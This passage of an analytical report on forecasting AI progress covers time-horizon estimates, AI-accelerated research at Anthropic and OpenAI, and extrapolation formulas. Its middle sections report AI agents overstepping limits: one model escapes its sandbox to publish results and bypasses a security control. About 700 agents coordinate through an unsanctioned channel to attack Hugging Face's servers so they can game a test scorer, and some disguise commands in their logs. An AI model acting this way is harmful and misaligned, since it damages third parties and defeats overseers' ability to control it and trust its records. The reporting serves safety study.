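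The estimate for Astra is fragile because, as with METR's suite, the model failed too few tasks. It scored at least 98% on ten of the problem sets. A curve fitted to the short-answer results alone gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary problem sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Adding only three imaginary sets, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, gave 43 minutes. Leaving out the sets that were too easy gave 9 minutes.

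One reader asked what justified the imaginary failures. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, and that they would be surprised if it could do a 32-hour task without reasoning. That is plausible, but the assumption changes the result eightfold, so it deserves at least as much attention as the result. The horizon also ranges from about 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles to more than two hours on spotting sabotage in records of another agent's actions. Requiring an 80% success rate lowers the overall estimate to about a minute and a half.

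Even so, most of these estimates are higher than the researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. AISI's estimate for Astra, based only on mathematics, was also 30 minutes.

People disagreed about how much trouble a model can plan in that time. Another reader argued that a few minutes is long enough for a person to consider escaping and choose a first step that looks harmless, and that an agent could do this repeatedly during a long task. Someone else replied that up to an hour is too short to plan an ambitious project or evade good monitors, provided companies use the monitors competently. A long plan has to build on earlier conclusions, and a model that never writes them down has limited ways of carrying them forward. But the model may not need to write down anything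 that looks like reasoning. When the researchers added 500 meaningless counting numbers to competition mathematics questions, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points.

### A model that kept trying

The agents in the best-documented incidents of 2026 still wrote down much of their reasoning, so people could later work out what they had been trying to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During a test on the NanoGPT speedrun contest, the model found a useful improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only in the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions tell entrants to publish their work. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment so that it could publish.

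Persistence clearly mattered here, because earlier models had given up on publishing when the environment blocked them. Their good behaviour depended partly on giving up easily. The model seems to have been trying only to finish the task as the contest described it, and the harm was small. Other entrants used its improvement in their own record-setting entries.

In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security control blocked it, the model found a way around it and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because a series of actions that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole run and can stop it.

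OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep them within their limits. So some violations in long runs may be closer to forgetting than to defiance. Forgetting does not explain the speedrun, where the model spent an hour overcoming an obstacle.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it said its agents were linked to a much larger attack.

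### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and they were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

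Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to ask other agents for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they gained control of servers and copied private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

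The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

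These agents recognized that they were in a test, and this made them behave worse, whereas worries about test recognition usually assume that a model will behave well when it thinks someone is watching. Some learned to make one command look like another in the records of their runs. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though every case they saw was a small, obvious trial. The agents' written reasoning suggests that the deception was aimed at the automated scorer, not at people.

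Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The evidence about the agents' motives supports him. They joined the attack because they expected it to help with cheating and because they were inclined to help other agents. Even so, many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

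Persistence mattered even more here than in the speedrun, because an agent that gave up after an hour would have had little reason to join a three-day project. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the collection but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents responsible also used extremely large amounts of reasoning, and some had budgets for several days.

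(ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which is more than the 22% of tasks OpenAI's models had never solved. One explanation is that models had produced some of the earlier "correct" answers by other routes.)

The attack also shows that a project can outlast the agents working on it. The agent that first asked for help handed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments that agents gave one another while it was active. Other agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gain information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A time horizon measured on one agent at a time does not capture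 what agents can achieve as a group. However, the agents also duplicated work and got in one another's way.

The investigation has some weaknesses. OpenAI chose which dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the report mentions every important omission. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in Sol's work and expect they missed others. The main sequence of events is better supported, because OpenAI's own account largely agrees with it.

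Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. In November, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) linked to a separate OpenAI report on that breach. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

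Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and cite an AISI incident report about unsanctioned behaviour in its own hacking tests. OpenAI believes its agents learned to contact one another because it had trained models to cooperate in teams, and that they carried the habit into tasks where it had not allowed contact. If agents from several companies contact one another in this way, the cause is probably not peculiar to one training run.

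### Arrived danger or faulty tests

These incidents may show that a dangerous capability had arrived before formal tests or forecasts recorded it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, quoted by Small (2026), that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". AISI's simulated networks leave out three features of the attack on Hugging Face: the agents had to find their own way in, the network belonged to a real company, and the company's staff responded.

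On the other reading, the incidents mainly show that the tests were badly designed. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, very large budgets and a shared service they could use to communicate, and for days it did not notice what they were doing. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim, but they think the safeguards against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

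Bad test design gave the agents an opportunity and a reason to attack, but they succeeded because they could find previously unknown flaws in real systems and use them to take control of servers. Better-designed tests would make such accidents rarer but would not make the agents less capable. A criminal with a comparable model would give it a reason to attack and could remove any of its safeguards. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach this level of capability soon.

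The test conditions matter much more for estimating how often agents will attack without being told to. Most of OpenAI's agents never joined the message board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that joined were 6% of the total. Those 1,200 came mostly from tasks that no model had solved. An agent with a solvable task and a modest budget would have much less reason to look for a way to cheat. But companies will sometimes give agents impossible tasks by mistake, so the problem won't be confined to tests. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

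The harm was also far below what OpenAI's framework counts as severe. Hugging Face cut the agents off two days after they took control of the first of its servers. The harm done in that time doesn't show how much damage they could have done, because many of the leading agents had stopped running on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. One successful attack also doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

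This incident would not have fulfilled the sample forecast at the start of this report. The forecast required a single agent to succeed in at least 10 of 20 separate attempts, but the attack on Hugging Face was one episode involving about 700 agents. Nobody had estimated beforehand how long the attack would take a person, either. A forecaster who cares about network attacks should therefore state how many agents may work together and how much computing they may use in total.

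## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Most forecasts of when dangerous agents will arrive extend a trend. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a dangerous task is ten doublings away, agents will be able to do it in 36 months. This forecast assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last. If agents help researchers build better agents, later doublings may take less time, and the forecast date would then be too late. For example, if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take about 23 months instead of 36.

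A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by counting AI's effect twice. If AI has already sped up research, a trend fitted to the past year's data includes that speedup, and the forecaster shouldn't add a bonus for it. So a forecaster needs to know how much AI speeds up research now and whether the effect is still growing.

### How a twelvefold gain becomes a doubling

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR's estimate for Anthropic's overall progress is only about twofold. Both figures could be right if the twelvefold gain applies to only part of the work. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times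 faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

> overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and agents do 55 hours of the work 12 times faster. That work then takes about 4.6 hours, the other 45 hours stay the same, and the whole project takes about 50 hours. The 55% is the share that would reconcile the two figures, not a measurement. The table gives the overall speed-up for other values.

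| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 12 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 55% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 20.0 |

Once agents do 55% of the work 12 times faster, making them even faster at that work adds little to the overall speed-up. Extending that 12-fold gain to 80% of the work would nearly double the overall speed-up.

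The share must refer to working time before AI helped. In the 100-hour project, AI-assisted work now takes up only 9% of the total time. Someone who surveyed researchers today and put 9% into the formula would conclude that AI had sped up the project by less than a tenth. OpenAI similarly notes in its September report that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

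### What staff mean by a speed-up

A researcher who reports a large gain from AI may be thinking of a favourite task or of the whole job. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under this definition, AI gives a fourfold speed-up if the company would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or losing them all and having its technical staff do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely.

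AI can also speed up work more than it increases the work's value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. This makes sense if people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but the extra nine may add little value. METR also gave tentative reasons to doubt that the value gains were as large as respondents reported.

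In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its use of such answers. METR concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

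Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

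Suppose research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else fixed. Eight times as much code would then double the output. But if agents wrote twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as many lines would be equivalent to only four times as much code, and output would rise by 59%. The estimate depends heavily on how much code matters to research and how many extra lines agents write, and neither is well known.

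### What the formula leaves out

Computing power limits how many ideas researchers can test. If a team has enough for 100 experiments a month and agents let it design 300, two thirds will have to wait. OpenAI reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its supply of computing power had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

But the formula assumes that researchers do the same work as before, only faster. AI could also help them choose better work. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and agents help raise that to one in five, progress doubles with the same number of experiments. Agents also save computing power when they catch a mistake before an expensive run.

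Estimates of staff productivity also can't show how fast models are improving. Some progress comes from added computing power rather than researchers' work, so METR had to measure the rate of improvement directly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes their report at length, Anthropic let them see test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, headcounts, and staff surveys. They interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with the two Anthropic researchers they considered best informed about acceleration. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

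The main result that METR could publish concerns the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

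The later scores include three unreleased models, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae, Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR said its own figure was higher because it had data from newer models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from adding training compute, and that half has continued at its old pace, the other half would have to be 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

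METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls this very uncertain. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, describes some of the evidence. The acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One Anthropic researcher credited some promising discoveries entirely to people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude". AI mostly helped by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

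The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. A model that speeds up research in October will not improve test scores until researchers have changed how they work and trained another model. If scores began rising faster that same month, the acceleration probably had another cause at first. METR agrees that other causes played a large part in late 2025, and its 80% figure is for a year later.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas for algorithms. It found no significant ones, but it isn't confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived. It treated the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to a company-wide speed-up.

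### Whether the pace really doubled

An acceleration can look large because progress was slow beforehand. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay, who redrew METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. If 15 was unusually low and the normal rate was 20, the acceleration would be 1.45-fold. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost always found that progress had become about twice as fast. These checks make it less likely that the result is an artifact of the calculation, but they can't correct for a whole period of slow progress.

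The pace of AI progress has also changed before. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with earlier models on four measures. On three of them, the best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress about two to three times as fast. The fourth, built from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration. Around the time of the change, developers were using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power to think with, so these new methods could explain the faster progress even if AI did not speed up the research.

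The philosopher Toby Ord points to the Mythos models, which came from a much larger training run. A larger run usually brings a one-off gain. If an index normally rises 15 points a year and one new model adds 10 points at once, it will rise 25 points that year, even if the pace is the same before and after the jump. Rodriguez reports that when Ord allowed for a jump, the acceleration fell to about 1.4-fold. The jump was large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview's score implied 2.86 doublings of the time horizon since Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

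There may have been both a jump and a faster trend. When dprkay's redrawn chart allowed for both, growth after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier rate, or 1.69 times if the faster trend started ten weeks later to give researchers time to benefit from the new model. Forecasters need to distinguish a jump from a faster trend because a jump brings future dates forward once, while a faster trend keeps bringing them forward. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

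Anthropic may also have sped up because it was catching up with its rivals, since copying known methods is easier than discovering new ones. Its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says this could reflect either catching up or Anthropic having tuned its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

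Finally, the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check. OpenAI's figures for delegated research suggest that progress on ordinary work may be slower, at least when an agent has to be reliable. Tests can also understate progress. METR notes that scores on mathematics tests have hardly accelerated, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. So the true acceleration in useful ability could be smaller or larger than 1.9-fold, though the evidence from real work gives more reason to suspect it is smaller.

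### Money as a rival explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. According to Naam, their analysis does not determine how much of the gain came from AI.

METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this argument, because Anthropic could also have spent more on experiments, data and staff. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions hiring as another possible cause, and by dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report brought it up. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic removed the details. Rodriguez reports METR's view that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain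 why it has lasted.

Spending and AI overlap as explanations for faster progress, because agents cost money. If a company doubles its spending on agents and makes faster progress, that is evidence for both. A better test would compare what the agents achieved with what the same money could have bought without them. If $1 million of agent work achieves only as much as $1 million of extra salaries, AI hasn't made research cheaper. If it achieves ten times as much, AI is a more useful explanation than spending. The public version of METR's report doesn't contain the figures for this comparison.

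### How much outsiders can check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka, the missing material includes estimates of how much training has sped up, forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and the contributions of computing, data and algorithms. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

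The evidence METR couldn't publish didn't point clearly to one answer either. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report disagreements and uncertainty within METR's team. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, but outsiders can't test this.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster and make the risks worse. That is a good reason to hide a new training method but a weaker one to hide an estimate of how much faster training has become, because a competitor would learn much less from the estimate about how to copy the result.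 McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy.

### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI reported a much smaller change on a similar index two weeks later. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives its growth as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI warns that its models score higher on its own version of the index than on Epoch's.

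This comparison probably understates any acceleration, because Epoch's longer period includes most of OpenAI's shorter one. Suppose progress was 10 points one year and 17 the next. The second year would be 70% faster than the first, but only 26% faster than the two-year average of 13.5. OpenAI's figure also comes from comparing one company with the whole frontier, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, but they don't support the assumption that every leading developer has doubled its pace.

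OpenAI has published another measure, *log-perplexity*, which describes how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that log-perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Ord suspects that the pattern comes from how log-perplexity was measured, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

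OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those in safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them, though models had helped carry them out. Pretraining researchers had developed some solutions together with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

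AI could still be speeding up the research despite these answers. If people come up with all the ideas and agents do most of the testing, the ideas will arrive at the same rate but reach finished models sooner. This speedup reaches its limit when agents can test ideas faster than people can think of good ones. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

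Anthropic's automation index measures how much of the company's research Claude leads, with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Even if that work had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed would also require a lot of AI help with the remaining 74%, which fits METR's finding that most of the gain comes from assistance.

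### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Doubling the pace of research doesn't necessarily lead to another doubling. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one may take more work. Suppose that one doubling of the time horizon makes research *a* times as fast, while the next doubling requires *b* times as much work. The next doubling will then take *b*/*a* times as long as the last. The doublings come closer together if *a* is larger than *b*, and spread out if *b* is larger, even though AI is still speeding up research.

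Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months. At a constant pace, ten doublings would take three years. Now suppose every doubling makes research 1.3 times as fast. The ten will take about 26 months if each needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, but more than six years if each needs 1.5 times as much. More staff and computing can also raise *a*, so spending may keep bringing the doublings closer together for a while, until money runs short and they slow down.

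The speed-up formula also limits *a*. If agents could only help with 55% of the work, research could become at most 2.2 times as fast, and each better agent would add less than the one before. The feedback can continue only if agents take on new kinds of work. Anthropic's automation index suggests they are, and METR expects no significant bottleneck within a year. But the index doesn't measure whether the remaining work is harder to hand over, and METR's tests of judgement suggest that some of it is.

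METR's measurement can't yet show whether the feedback from AI to AI research is sustaining itself. The index would follow a steeper straight line if AI doubled the pace of research and then added nothing more, but it would curve upwards if the feedback sustained itself. METR thinks the acceleration may still be increasing and can't rule out much faster progress within six months. Dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, but a handful of models is too few to distinguish a curve from a straight line with a jump in it. Growth well above 1.9 times the old rate in 2027 would be evidence that the feedback is strengthening, unless spending also surged.

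### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold describes AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

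After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, though she wasn't speaking for the whole organisation. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later said in its IPO filing that it had crossed it, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. Naam, writing shortly afterwards, describes Anthropic as saying that it will cross the threshold soon. The two accounts may differ because the filing relies partly on expectations about future models.

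Whether the threshold has been met depends partly on what it is supposed to measure. If AI caused 80% of an increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of a doubling. But the policy compares progress with the average pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR compared it with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was slower in the earlier period, the total acceleration by the policy's baseline is greater than 1.9-fold, although new training methods would account for some of it.

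Developers also need to choose a unit of progress. For a pilot study of forecasters, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Some forecasters still seemed to interpret the term differently. An index like the AECI could give a different answer, because nobody has shown that each point on the index takes the same amount of research.

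Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as reaching its High threshold for AI self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI has released with that rating. METR's range for Anthropic is still well below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Anthropic had planned to make its models much harder to steal, and to monitor all of its internal AI development, by the time it crossed its threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company says in the filing only that it is evaluating the implications. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic's models would advance as much during a six-month delay in adding those protections as they used to in a year.

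## Turning the evidence into dates

To turn a rate of progress into a date, a forecaster must also estimate how far AI still has to go. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now at METR, tried to measure that distance in computing power. She explained her draft report in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

### Biological anchors

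Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and then when somebody would be able to afford that much. Training works by trial and error on a vast scale, as Karnofsky explains in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, so the cost depends on how long each trial lasts. In simplified form, her estimate was

> training compute = compute per second of thinking × horizon length in seconds × number of examples

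The *horizon length* is how long a model must act before its performance can be judged. A prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, while decisions about how to run a company might take years to judge. All else equal, a model that needs 1,000 minutes of experience per example takes 1,000 times as much compute to train as one that needs a minute. Cotra therefore expected AI to master long-horizon tasks later than short ones.

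Cotra didn't know which horizon length a transformative AI would need, so she tried short, medium and long ones, the longest running to years per example. These were three of her six "biological anchors". The other three were based on a human's learning from birth to adulthood, the human genome, and the whole of evolution. According to Epoch AI, she gave the six anchors a combined 90% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. Her median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s.

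That now looks about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well. Her large error was expecting better training methods to make computing about 30% more productive each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% growth makes the same computing power 3.7 times as productive, while 200% growth makes it 243 times as productive. Her main source had measured progress on an old image-recognition test, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. She had warned that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

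The horizon assumption predicted the order in which models would learn tasks better than it predicted how much training they would need. Models learned short tasks before long ones, but they did not need training examples as long as the tasks they now complete. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program that would take an engineer weeks, yet models like it learn mainly by predicting text and then practise on tasks they can finish in hours. An early reader of Cotra's draft anticipated this, pointing out how much GPT-3 had learned from very short examples.

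Cotra's horizon length is the experience a model needs before it gets feedback, whereas METR's time horizon is the time a person needs for a task. The two might still be related, because time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, and so has computing power after allowing for better algorithms. Cotra's formula would predict this equal growth if developers used all the extra computing to train on longer tasks. The match could also be a coincidence, because time horizons grew only about threefold a year before 2024.

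### Extending the horizon

Many forecasters now skip computing power and extend the time horizon itself. If it keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

> waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

where log₂ gives the number of doublings needed. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capabilities index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, according to Naam. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours. The target is 50 times as long, which is 5.64 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach it in about 20 months, or mid-2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would need about 40 months and get there around the start of 2030.

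The table shows how the date changes with the target and with the period used to fit the trend. The 2.9-month doubling time is METR's January 2026 estimate for models released since 2024.

| Target | Doubling every 2.9 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | March 2027 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 | Around the start of 2030 |
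| Five working years (10,000 hours) | August 2028 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |

An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon in September was 20 hours, every date in the middle column becomes only 3.6 months later. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays the one-year target by 19 months.

Some dangers require a much shorter horizon. The sample forecast at the start of this report concerned a network attack that would take a skilled person 40 hours, and Todd estimates that agents already complete tasks of that length. The timing of such an attack therefore depends mostly on factors the horizon doesn't measure, such as how defenders respond and how hacking differs from programming.

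### Correcting for real work

Agents have shorter horizons at work than on benchmarks. Naam's 33-fold correction reduces a 40-hour horizon to about 1.2 hours, which raises the number of doublings needed to reach a one-year horizon to 10.7. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 39 months and moves the date from mid-2028 to the end of 2029.

However, Naam measured the 33-fold gap at an 80% success rate, and Todd's 40 hours is probably a 50% horizon, because Naam's own benchmark estimate at 80% is nine hours. Applying the gap to Todd's figure therefore probably mixes two success rates. The horizons at work that the earlier comparison derived from OpenAI's October figures are a starting point that avoids this problem.

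| Success rate on real work | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Date for a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | Autumn 2029 |
| 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 3.6 months | Summer 2030 |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | Early 2047 |

The last row shows how late a date a sceptic could get from the same method. It depends on the growth rate at 80% success, the least reliable number in OpenAI's data, so 2047 is a poor forecast. But nobody can rule out slow growth at high success rates until developers publish more months of data.

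### Growth faster than exponential

The formula assumes every doubling takes the same amount of time. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, agents reach 2,000 hours in 16 months instead of 20. If each later one takes 10% more time, they reach it in nearly 26 months.

The gap between benchmarks and work also matters less if progress accelerates. At a constant doubling time, the 33-fold correction adds 18 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the correction adds eight months, because the extra doublings come at the end, when they are fastest. This helps explain why people who expect AI to speed up its own development worry less about Naam's gap than he does.

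Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially because long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Cotra notes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that several people can rarely share a one-hour debugging job, whereas a year-long software project usually divides into pieces that take a few weeks. If agents could do 80-hour tasks reliably, some might act as managers, splitting up a large project and handing out the parts. A team of agents might then complete 2,000-hour projects one doubling from now, in early 2027.

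Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Two months is about 330 hours, which is three doublings from 40 hours, so even that obstacle would last only until about August 2027. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how long a large team would take. On that scale, a year-long project that a team could finish in a month would count as a month, and horizons would grow more slowly.

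### The model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project tries to calculate the acceleration instead of assuming it. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted to give people something concrete to disagree with or build on. The scenario was not quite their central forecast, as lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his own median to 2028 by the time it appeared.

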